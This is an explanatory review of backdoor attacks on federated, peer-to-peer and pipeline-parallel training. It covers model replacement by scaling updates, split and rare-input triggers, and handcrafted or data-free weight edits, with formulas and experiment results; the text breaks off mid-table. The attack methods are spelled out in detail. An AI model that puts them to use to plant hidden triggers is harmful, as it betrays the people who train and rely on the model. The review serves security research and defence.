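# Backdoors in federated and distributed learning implanted without the original training data

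## What is a backdoor, and how do many parties train one model?

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A keyboard maker can use it to improve next-word prediction without collecting users' messages, and hospitals can use it to build a shared image classifier without pooling their scans. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and an averaging algorithm that much later work still starts from.

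A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except a stop sign with a certain sticker, which it reads as a speed limit. Federated learning lets strangers implant backdoors because clients contribute directly to the shared model and nobody else can see the data they trained on. Most backdoor attacks, though, start from examples of the task with the trigger added. Keeping the data private could therefore protect against backdoors, depending on how much an attacker can do with the model alone.

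### One round of federated averaging

A round begins when a central server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, the one they all share. Each client runs ordinary training on its local examples, often for several passes, and ends up with its own version of the weights. It returns that version or, equivalently, the difference between it and the model it received. That difference is the update. The server then takes an average in which clients with more examples count for more:

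$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s weights after local training in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all $K$ clients. Suppose the model has a single weight, currently 0.50, and three clients all take part in the round.

| Client | Examples | Weight after training | Update | Share of average | Contribution |
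|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.1 | +0.04 |
| B | 300 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.3 | +0.03 |
| C | 600 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.6 | −0.06 |

The contributions add up to +0.01, so the new global weight is 0.51. Client A's training moved the weight by 0.40, but only a tenth of that reached the global model. This dilution is the first obstacle to implanting a backdoor, and attackers have responded by scaling up their updates. They can also exploit the example counts, since a client can lie about how much data it has, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*.

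Whether averaging the weights of separately trained networks produces a useful model can depend on their starting weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks, each trained on a different set of 600 handwritten digits. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this condition because every client in a round starts from the same global model.

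Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the paper that brought backdoors into this field, write the round in terms of updates and count all selected clients equally:

$$G^{t+1} = G^{t} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^{t}\right)$$

$G$ is the global model, and $L_i$ is client $i$'s local model. Here $n$ is the number of participants rather than examples, and the server has selected $m$ of them. $\eta$ sets how far the global model moves each round. When $\eta = n/m$, the plain average of the local models replaces the global model completely, and smaller values move it only part of the way toward that average.

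A client receives the global model and learns about the other clients only what it can infer from the average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that a malicious client controls its local data, its training procedure and the weights it submits, and that it can change its approach from round to round. The client doesn't control the aggregation rule or anyone else's training. The server can choose the rule and, in the basic scheme, read every update, but it has no evidence of how a client produced its update.

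### Peers and pipelines

A central server is a single point of failure and a party that everyone has to trust, so some designs do without one. In decentralised federated learning the clients form a network, and each exchanges weights only with its neighbours. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks in this setting, give the averaging step for client $i$ as

$$w_{i,t+1} = \alpha\, w_{i,t+\frac{1}{2}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AGG}\left(\{w_{j,t+\frac{1}{2}} : j \in N_i\}\right)$$

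The half-step marks weights after local training and before any mixing, $N_i$ is the set of neighbours, and AGG is the rule the client uses to aggregate its neighbours' models. $\alpha$ is the share of its own model that the client keeps, one half by default in the benchmark. If the three clients from the example are in a line, A–B–C, and AGG is a simple mean, A mixes its 0.90 with B's 0.60 and gets 0.75. B mixes its 0.60 with 0.65, the mean of its two neighbours, and gets 0.625. C gets 0.50. The clients now have three different models where the server would have produced one, and these models move closer together only over many rounds.

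In a peer-to-peer network, a user's influence fades with distance. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a chain of five users who each average equally over themselves and their neighbours. The fifth user's update reaches the first at 1/54 of its original strength. A peer sees more of its neighbours' updates than a federated client sees of other clients', because it receives each one before they are combined. But no participant sees the whole network. In the benchmark's default set-up, each of 20 clients has ten neighbours, so a peer checking a round's updates can compare only some of them, whereas a server could compare them all.

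Both arrangements require every machine to hold the entire model, and a model with billions of weights may not fit on a volunteer's computer. Pipeline parallelism splits the layers among machines instead. The first machine runs a batch of text through its layers and passes the results, called activations, to the second, and so on to the last, where the system computes the error. Gradients, which indicate how each value should change to reduce that error, then travel back along the line, and each machine adjusts its own layers. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) stress in *SENTINEL* that a corrupted signal from one stage can spread through the stages after it, because pipeline workers feed activations and activation gradients directly into one another's computations. Workers with full copies instead send weight gradients, which the system can aggregate by a robust rule. Large systems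 often combine full copies with pipelines by having several machines hold the same stage and work on different batches.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), a machine in the middle of the pipeline has no direct access to the text of the prompts or the model's output. It can alter the values it passes on and the layers it holds, which in the experiment were four out of sixteen.

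People have already trained large models over the internet in both ways. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days, and no single party held the complete weights. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), peers who could join and leave freely trained a 72-billion-parameter model by exchanging heavily compressed updates.

### What counts as a backdoor

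In image classification the trigger is often a small patch. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, write a triggered image as

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ the trigger pattern and $m$ a mask of zeros and ones that marks where the pattern goes, for instance a checkerboard of four by four pixels in one corner. In a language model the trigger can be a word in the prompt. It can also be something that nobody added. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a "semantic" backdoor that makes a classifier label all purple cars as birds, which works on photographs the attacker has never touched. That separates it from an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that an otherwise normal model gets it wrong. The adversarial example exploits boundaries that the model already draws between classes, and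 a backdoor moves them.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. Clean accuracy, which Nguyen and colleagues call main task accuracy, is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. With $f$ for the model, $\tilde{D}$ for the triggered test inputs, $\tau$ for the attacker's target label and $D$ for the ordinary test set with its true labels $y$:

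$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in \tilde{D} : f(x) = \tau\}|}{|\tilde{D}|} \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy means much alone. A broken classifier that answers "bird" to every picture has a perfect attack success rate for the target "bird", but its clean accuracy is only 10% on a balanced test with ten classes. The success rate also needs a baseline, because if the triggered test set includes real birds, a model with no backdoor will score around 10% on it. Low reported rates may therefore reflect only the make-up of the test set.

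Attacks are harder to score in peer networks because each client has its own model. Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest attack success rate on any benign client, along with the average and the lowest clean accuracy. Reporting the highest rate is cautious, but one badly affected client can make this rate high even if the backdoor never spread beyond it.

Backdoors differ from cruder sabotage because they must keep the model's accuracy on clean inputs high. In Byzantine or untargeted attacks, a participant sends garbage to stop training from converging, or pushes the model towards errors on all inputs. These attacks do real damage, but they are noticeable. Ersoy and colleagues note that anyone monitoring the training and validation loss could easily detect an earlier pipeline attack that flipped the signs of activations. A backdoor that works as intended leaves both losses looking normal.

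A backdoor is a property of a model's final weights, distinct from the method used to implant it. The usual method is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives them the target label, so the model learns the backdoor during training. Hong and colleagues argue that the field had come to treat this method as the definition of a backdoor. An attacker who can edit the weights directly needs no poisoned examples. In federated learning, every client has something close to that power, because it submits a list of numbers that may come from honest training, training on poisoned data, or direct editing.

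### Four meanings of "data-free"

So an attacker may need no training data. This claim means different things in different papers, and the differences affect how much protection keeping the data private gives.

The weakest version of "without the original training data" still requires a small number of samples from the same task. Hong and colleagues write that their attacker doesn't need the training data. It doesn't need the training set itself, but it does run about 100 samples from the same distribution through the network to find which neurons it can alter without hurting accuracy. Such samples are easy to find online when the task uses everyday photographs, but may be hard to get when it uses one hospital's scans.

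In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) define "data-free" in a footnote as having no access to the training or testing data. Their attacker still uses real data, called substitute data, but collects it from other tasks or the internet, and it can be unrelated to the model's task. In *DarkFed*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2024) call such data a shadow dataset and also try images of random noise, with every pixel drawn from a Gaussian or uniform distribution.

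The attacker with the least data has no inputs of any kind. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (NeurIPS 2024), Cao, Jia and colleagues compute their changes to the network from its weights and the permitted range of input values, such as pixel brightness between 0 and 1. They put "data-free" in quotation marks when they discuss an earlier attack that depends on substitute data, and they classify Hong and colleagues' method as one that needs clean samples.

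All four versions assume that the attacker has the model. In ordinary federated learning, the server sends the global model to every client it selects, so an attacker who controls one of those clients gets it without extra effort. The pipeline is the exception because each machine receives only its own layers. An attacker there would have to get the rest elsewhere, for example from a public base model.

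Which version matters depends on the attacker. A real hospital that turns malicious has its own scans and can poison them in the usual way. The stricter versions matter for fake clients, which an attacker creates in software and which have no real user or task data. If noise, or no data at all, is enough to implant a backdoor, then a lack of task data doesn't stop these clients.

### Secure aggregation

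Updates can reveal the data they were trained on. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a keyboard model in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Common designs have at least one weight per word that changes only when the user has typed that word, so a server could learn which words someone recently typed by finding the nonzero entries in their update. But the server only needs sums over the clients to compute the average. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server those sums while hiding each client's contribution.

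Each of the three clients from the first example multiplies its update by its number of examples, which gives 40, 30 and −60. The sum is 10, and dividing by the 1,000 examples gives the same +0.01 as before. Now suppose each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 10,000. A and B agree on 7,000, A and C on 2,500, and B and C on 4,800, and the first client in each pair adds the number. A then sends 9,540, B sends 7,830 and C sends 2,640, each of which looks random to the server. Because each random number is added once and subtracted once, they cancel in the sum, which is 20,010 and wraps around to 10.

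Phones drop out, and a missing client leaves masks that don't cancel. Clients therefore share encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that those who remain can help the server remove the leftover masks. A second mask on each update prevents the server from abusing this recovery step by falsely claiming that a client has dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues report that the protocol uses 1.73 times the traffic of unprotected updates for about a thousand users with a million 16-bit values each, when up to a third of the users fail to finish. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a version that is secure against an adversary who controls up to a third of the devices and sees everything on the server.

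These are guarantees of secrecy. The 2016 analysis assumes that users follow the protocol honestly, and the masks hide a malicious update as well as an honest one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, since the server can neither notice an anomalous update nor trace it to a sender. They allowed that future systems might detect anomalies without exposing anyone's data. Until then, a project with a server has to decide whether it worries more about a curious server or a dishonest client, because many defences compare individual updates, which the masks hide. Peers who exchange unmasked updates can inspect what their neighbours send, but according to Pasquini and colleagues, this also lets them reconstruct one another's training data.

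## How does a malicious update survive averaging?

The simplest attack on a federated model is for one client to poison its own training examples, train as usual and submit the result, but this mostly fails. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used it as their baseline and found that averaging cancelled most of the attacker's contribution and that the global model quickly forgot the rest. The attack worked only if the server selected the attacker often, and even then it was very slow. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) trained one of ten clients on 1,000 copies of a single mislabelled picture, and the global model still didn't learn the wrong label. They note that about 50 poisoned examples had been enough in earlier work on centralised training.

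Attackers can counter this dilution by enlarging the malicious update until it outweighs the others, or by choosing a backdoor that the honest clients' training does little to correct.

### Model replacement

Suppose the server selects ten clients with equal amounts of data and takes the plain average of their updates. One weight in the global model is 0.50, and the attacker has trained a backdoored model in which that weight is 0.90. The global model has almost finished training, so the nine honest clients submit only small changes to this weight, between −0.04 and +0.03, which add up to +0.01.

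| | Attacker's update | Sum of all ten updates | New global weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without scaling | +0.40 | +0.41 | 0.541 |
| Scaled by ten | +4.00 | +4.01 | 0.901 |

Without scaling, averaging reduces the attacker's change to a tenth of its size. If the attacker first multiplies the update by ten, the global weight ends up almost exactly where the attacker wants it. But the submitted change is then 4.00, while no honest client moved the weight by more than 0.04 in that round. A real attacker multiplies the change in every weight by the same factor, so the overall size of the update also grows tenfold.

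Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement, because the attacker's model $X$ takes the place of the global model. They set the result of the server's averaging rule equal to $X$ and solve for the model $\tilde{L}_m$ that the attacker must submit:

$$\tilde{L}_m^{t+1} = \frac{n}{\eta}X - \left(\frac{n}{\eta}-1\right)G^t - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right) \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X-G^t\right)+G^t$$

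As before, $G$ is the global model, $n$ the number of participants, $m$ the number selected and $\eta$ the server's step size. The sum covers the honest clients' updates, which the approximation leaves out because the attacker can't see them. The remaining term is the attacker's own change, $X - G^t$, multiplied by $n/\eta$. For a plain average, $n/\eta$ equals $m$, which is ten in the example.

Leaving out the honest updates makes the attack slightly inaccurate. Putting the scaled model back into the averaging rule gives

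$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right)$$

so the global model misses the attacker's target by exactly what the honest clients contribute. In the example that is 0.001. Early in training it could be far more. If each of the nine honest clients lowered the weight by 0.30, the scaled attack would leave it at 0.63 instead of 0.90.

Honest updates tend to be similar early in training because every client's data contains the same basic patterns, such as frequent words and common shapes. Later updates mostly reflect what is peculiar to each client's data, and they cancel out when averaged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this over 10,000 rounds of training a word predictor. Backdoors from the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those implanted after round 1,000 tended to last. They say model replacement works in any round but works better near convergence,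 whereas Bhagoji and colleagues say it is ineffective before the model converges. An attacker can't choose when the server selects it, but many federated models keep training after convergence and deployment, so it may get many chances late in training.

The attacker also has to know roughly how much to scale. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, count this as a limitation, since the right factor depends on details such as the number of users and the size of their datasets. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that in word prediction, smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy and larger ones didn't break the model's ordinary predictions. In image models, a large factor can do more damage. When Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, scaled updates by a factor of 110 on Tiny-imagenet, a dataset with 200 classes of small photographs, ordinary accuracy fell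 to 2.75% in the round of the attack.

If two attackers each submit a full replacement in the same round, the global model moves twice as far as intended. Xie and colleagues got poor results when all their attackers submitted scaled updates at once, and *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that simultaneous replacements very often made gradients explode and stopped training altogether.

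### The original experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. In the first, 100 simulated clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and the server picked ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a striped wall behind them, as birds. The second task was next-word prediction, with 83,293 Reddit users as the clients and 100 of them in each round. The trigger was the start of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", which the attacker wanted the model to complete with "delicious". In both tasks, the server's settings gave each update a weight of about one hundredth, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100.

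A single attacker who took part in one round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning alone failed under the same conditions. In word prediction, the attacker could implant ten backdoors at once, with at least 90% accuracy on each, while main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The researchers also measured average backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds for attackers who controlled different shares of the clients.

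| Task | Result compared | Share needed with model replacement | Share needed with data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same high backdoor accuracy | 1% | 20% |
| Reddit | About 50% backdoor accuracy | 0.01% | 2.5% |

On Reddit, the 0.01% of users needed for model replacement is eight, and the 2.5% needed for data poisoning is about 2,000. The paper's introduction instead gives 400 for data poisoning, which doesn't match the 2.5%, but replacement needs far fewer clients by either count.

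The image results rest on very few photographs. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 suitable green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of striped walls. The researchers gave the attacker all but three of each and tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of those three. A score near 100% therefore shows little about green cars in general. The test with a pixel pattern is more convincing on this point because an attacker can add the pattern to any image. Replacement implanted that backdoor too, while the score for data poisoning stayed at 10%, the share of real birds in the dataset.

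Plain averaging is still just as vulnerable. In *Bypassing Krum* (2026), a scaled backdoor had an attack success rate of 98.52% under plain averaging. The rate was only 7.91% under Krum, a rule that adopts the one update closest to its neighbours, and 5.35% under Multi-Krum, which averages several such updates. Norm clipping, which shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit, is also meant to counter scaling. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

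### Boosting one mistake in every round

Bhagoji and colleagues also scaled updates, but their attacker had the narrower goal of making the global model misclassify one particular input. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the attacker wanted the model to call one sandal a sneaker. They ran a similar test on census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker controlled one client, either among ten that all took part in every round or among 100 from which the server picked ten.

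The malicious client trained on the chosen picture with the wrong label and multiplied its update by $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the client's share of the average. With ten equal clients, that factor is ten. The global model assigned the wrong label to that picture with a confidence of 0.63 in the second round, 0.93 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. It still went on to perform well on ordinary test pictures. The attack worked long before convergence, at least on a small network with the attacker present in every round.

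Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this last condition is a weakness, because the attacker has to keep participating for the backdoor to last. They also point out that the attack changes the model's answer for only one picture. It has no trigger that an attacker could put on other inputs, so it is more limited than the backdoors in their own experiments, but it does show that a boosted update can carry a false answer through averaging.

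### Splitting the trigger

Xie and colleagues divided the trigger among several malicious clients. For images, they cut a pattern of white pixels into four pieces, and each of four attackers added a different piece to its own training images. For loan records, the trigger was a set of unusual values in six fields, split among three attackers with two fields each. At test time, the whole trigger activated the backdoor in the global model more often than any single piece did, even though none of the training data had contained the whole trigger.

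In the experiments without scaling, all the attackers took part in every round, and splitting the trigger among them always gave a higher success rate than having one attacker use the whole trigger. In the experiments with scaling, each attacker submitted one enlarged update. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the four attackers sharing the split trigger submitted theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker using the whole trigger did so in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger still worked on 89% of test images from outside the target class, compared with 21% for the whole trigger.

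But the split trigger had four clients attacking, while the other attack had only one. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues gave the lone attacker as many turns as the group, with proportionally fewer poisoned examples each time. The lone attacker then did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-imagenet, and the group did better on MNIST and the loan records. They consider this comparison unfair to the group, because one client attacks several times. When they instead cut the lone attacker's data per turn, the split trigger lasted longer on all three image datasets. *SoK* (2026), a later reassessment, attributes the split trigger's advantage mainly to the added attackers.

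### Rare inputs as triggers

Some backdoors need a smaller update than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the size of the update needed for several versions of the pasta sentence, using the same scaling each time. Teaching the model to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of size 53.3. With the rarer word "tastes" in place of "is", 26.7 was enough. Honest clients often write "is" and follow it with many different words, so their data counteracts the first backdoor more than the second.

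Wang and colleagues built an attack on this idea. Their triggers are whole natural inputs that an ordinary model would usually get right but that rarely occur in the clients' data. They call a set of inputs "$p$-edge-case" if each has a probability of at most $p$ under the data distribution, for some small $p$ above zero. They exclude zero because inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect.

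| Dataset | Clients | Rare input | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 3,383 | Sevens from 19th- and 20th-century Swedish church records | One |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A randomly chosen class |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
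| Reddit (next word) | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

In the simplest version, the malicious client trains as an honest one would, on a mixture of ordinary examples and mislabelled rare ones, and does not scale up its update. This plain data poisoning had failed before, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments it gradually implanted the backdoor, even with long gaps between the attacker's turns, provided that training ran for long enough. They report that their attacks succeed when between 0.5% and 1% of all clients are malicious. They attribute the earlier failures to too few rare examples in the attacker's data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker had 27 images of green cars to train on, while Wang and colleagues' attacker had 784 images of Southwest planes.

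The attack depends on honest clients lacking such examples. Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled versions of the rare inputs and found that the backdoor weakened in all five tasks as the honest share grew. It was still fairly strong when the rare inputs were split evenly between the attacker and honest clients. A project whose clients have varied data is therefore better protected, but only against triggers that occur in that data. The harm is also narrower than with a sticker or pixel pattern, because the backdoor affects only the rare inputs. Wang and colleagues stress that those inputs may come from small groups of people, such as members of one ethnic group or people with unusual handwriting.

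### What the attackers needed their own data for

All of these attackers had examples of the task. They used those examples to preserve clean accuracy, to teach the model the trigger and to resemble honest clients. An attacker without task data must do all three some other way.

Preserving clean accuracy matters most in model replacement, because the global model loses any accuracy that the attacker's model has lost. For the car backdoors, each malicious client trained on 640 ordinary images, as many as an honest client had. The pixel-pattern backdoor, the most flexible in those experiments, required 20,000, which is about 31 times as many and 40% of the whole training set. With fewer, the model overfitted and classified most images as birds. Xie and colleagues saw the same failure on MNIST when the attackers put the trigger on every training image, and the resulting model gave the target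 answer for any input.

A proof by Wang and colleagues expresses the requirement exactly. Let $W$ be the weights of one layer, $\Delta$ the attacker's change to them and $x$ the values that the layer receives for a given example. The change has to satisfy

$$\Delta x = 0 \ \text{ for ordinary examples}, \qquad \Delta x = W\varepsilon \ \text{ for backdoor examples}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a shift in the layer's input that would have made the original network give the attacker's answer. The first condition leaves every ordinary output as it was, and the second produces the backdoor. The proof assumes that the layer's inputs for the different examples are linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. Few real networks are that wide compared with their training sets. Still, the equations show what the ordinary examples are for: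 without them, or some substitute, an attacker can't tell which changes to the weights are harmless.

The attacker has to show the trigger in varied surroundings so that the model connects the target answer with the trigger and not with the rest of the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put their trigger sentence at the end of many different sequences of ordinary text. Xie and colleagues put their pixel patterns on the attackers' own images. Wang and colleagues relied less on the federation's data. They downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes from Google Images, kept 196 for training and rotated those to get 784 images. An outsider could collect the same photographs, but their attacker also mixed in ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

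Training on ordinary examples also makes a malicious update look more normal. In Bhagoji and colleagues' basic attack, the client trained only on the mislabelled picture. Its model was more than ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the global model in every round, a gap the server could have found by testing. In a stealthier version, the client also trained on its own share of the real data, and the gap was within ten points in 10 of 15 rounds. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training only on rare inputs moved the attacker's model further from the global model than training on a mixture of rare and ordinary inputs did. A fake client has no real examples to mix in, so its update may stand out even before any scaling.

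## Can a backdoor be written into a network's weights without its training data?

The attackers described so far used ordinary examples partly to learn which weight changes would preserve the model's normal behavior. An attacker who edits the weights directly can avoid most of that work by adding something that has no effect on ordinary inputs. Researchers have implanted backdoors in image classifiers this way, at first with about a hundred sample images and later with none. In all of these experiments, though, the attacker edited a fully trained model and delivered it without combining it with anyone else's updates.

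### A neuron that stays at zero

A neuron in a typical image classifier multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant called the bias. If the total is positive the neuron passes it on, and if the total is negative it passes on zero. Suppose one neuron depends on only two pixels in the corner of a picture, with brightness $a$ and $b$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes

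$$h = \max(0,\ a + b - 1.8)$$

This is above zero only when both pixels are nearly white. Suppose also that the network adds $50h$ to its score for "bird" and picks the class with the highest score.

| Picture | $a$ | $b$ | $h$ | "Cat" score | "Bird" score without the neuron | "Bird" score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat by a bright window | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
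| Cat on a sofa, with the trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Cat in the snow | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 6 | 1 | 8.5 |

On the first two pictures the neuron outputs zero, and multiplying that by fifty still adds nothing to any score. Clean accuracy is therefore preserved. The proof in *Attack of the Tails* required a backdoor to leave the network's outputs on ordinary examples unchanged. This neuron nearly meets that requirement, and an attacker can build it without ever having seen an ordinary example. The attacker only has to guess that few pictures have two white pixels in that corner.

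The cat in the snow is an exception, and the network now classifies it as a bird. Larger triggers make such errors rarer. If every pixel were independently random, about 2% of pictures would set off the two-pixel neuron, but a pattern of sixteen pixels would almost never appear by chance. The network also loses whatever the neuron contributed before the attacker took it over.

### Handcrafted backdoors

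Hong and colleagues note that trained networks contain many neurons that respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns and barely affect the answer. To measure this in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to pick out local patterns, they switched off the filters one at a time. For about 90% of the filters, this reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

The attack by Hong and colleagues takes over some of these little-used neurons. It strengthens their response to the trigger until their outputs on triggered and ordinary images hardly overlap, then connects them through the following layers to the score for the attacker's chosen class. Hong and colleagues also show that a single neuron can compute "not", "and" or "or". In principle, an attacker could therefore wire in any rule built from those three operations, but the experiments only test the usual backdoor, where a pattern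 in the image leads to one fixed answer.

The attack still needs about 100 samples (an appendix gives 250), partly to compare the neurons' outputs with and without the trigger. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack had a 100% success rate with 50 images, while data poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. Hong and colleagues assume that an attacker could collect similar images from public sources, but their experiments used images from each dataset's test set. So the results don't show how well the attack works with images that only resemble those in the dataset.

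The tests used four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and the faces of public figures (PubFigs). The networks ranged from a small fully connected one, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it, to the much deeper Inception-ResNet. The ranges below cover the different trigger patterns.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
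|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 97% | 94–95% | 100% |
| Fully connected | SVHN | 81% | 80–81% | 96–100% |
| Convolutional | SVHN | 89% | 86–88% | 99–100% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 96–100% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet | PubFigs | 98% | 99% | 99% |

In the combinations Hong and colleagues report, the success rate was at least 96%, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. They left out combinations in which the trigger didn't suit the task or in which both their attack and ordinary poisoning failed. For CIFAR-10 and the faces, they also adjusted the trigger pattern to suit the network, so the attacker couldn't use just any pattern. The edits themselves took a few minutes for the smaller networks and about an hour for the largest.

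The handcrafted backdoors were fairly hard to remove. After five more rounds of training on clean data, they still worked on at least 88% of triggered images. After fine-pruning, in which a defender deletes the filters that are least active on clean images, they worked on at least 81%. On CIFAR-10, however, backdoors implanted by data poisoning survived fine-pruning better than handcrafted ones, with success rates of 93% to 98% against 81% to 90%.

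Hong and colleagues don't believe any defence can catch every backdoor written directly into a network's weights. They compare the problem to finding a malicious fragment in a compiled program, and suggest that whoever trains a model should instead have to prove they trained it as agreed.

### Small changes to many weights

An earlier attack changed the weights in nearly the opposite way. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, wanted to know whether a backdoor could fit into changes so small that they might pass for rounding errors, such as those that appear when someone stores a model at lower precision. They started from a trained model with weights $\theta$ and looked for new weights $\theta'$ that satisfied

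$$\max_i |\theta'_i - \theta_i| \le \epsilon$$

so that no single weight moved by more than a small budget $\epsilon$. Within that limit they trained the model to give the attacker's answer on triggered examples and its original answers on everything else. An optimiser chose the changes, which could touch every weight, whereas Hong and colleagues made larger changes to selected neurons.

On CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues used a black patch in one corner of the image as the trigger, and the model was meant to classify images with the patch as "dog". They measured how often it did in three networks, with 20, 32 and 56 layers.

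| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.005$ | Backdoor success at $\epsilon = 0.002$ | Backdoor success at $\epsilon = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.48% | 87.27% | 18.11% | 90.62% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.34% | 90.43% | 36.78% | 99.42% |
| ResNet-56 | 93.27% | 91.95% | 75.39% | 99.92% |

Chance here is about 10%, because Garg and colleagues also counted pictures that really were dogs. The smaller budget was too tight for a reliable backdoor, especially in the shallower networks, and it reduced clean accuracy more than the larger budget did. Garg and colleagues suspect that when the weights can change only slightly, the optimiser uses those changes for the backdoor, and that a larger budget lets it both implant the backdoor and preserve clean accuracy. In tests on three sets of short texts, with an added word as the trigger, success rates were between 92% and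 100% at a budget of 0.01.

The attack by Garg and colleagues needs far more data than Hong and colleagues' method. Garg and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's training data, and they added a copy of every training example with the trigger inserted. They left the case of an attacker without that data to future work.

### One neuron per layer and no data

Hong and colleagues used their samples to find dispensable neurons and to check that those neurons stayed inactive on ordinary images. Cao and colleagues skipped both steps, choosing neurons largely at random and relying on a trigger pattern that ordinary images almost never contain.

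Their attack edits one neuron in each layer before the output, or one filter in a convolutional network, and joins these into a path. Like the neuron in the toy example, the first neuron depends only on the pixels where the trigger goes and stays at zero unless they closely match the trigger. Each later neuron takes its input only from the previous one and amplifies it. At the end of the path, the signal raises the score for the attacker's class and lowers all the others. The attacker chooses the trigger's position and size, but its pattern depends on the first neuron's weights.

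The attack success rate was 100% in all ten combinations of dataset and network. GTSRB contains images of road signs in 43 classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 96.49% | 95.51% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 99.03% | 99.01% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 81.30% | 81.01% |
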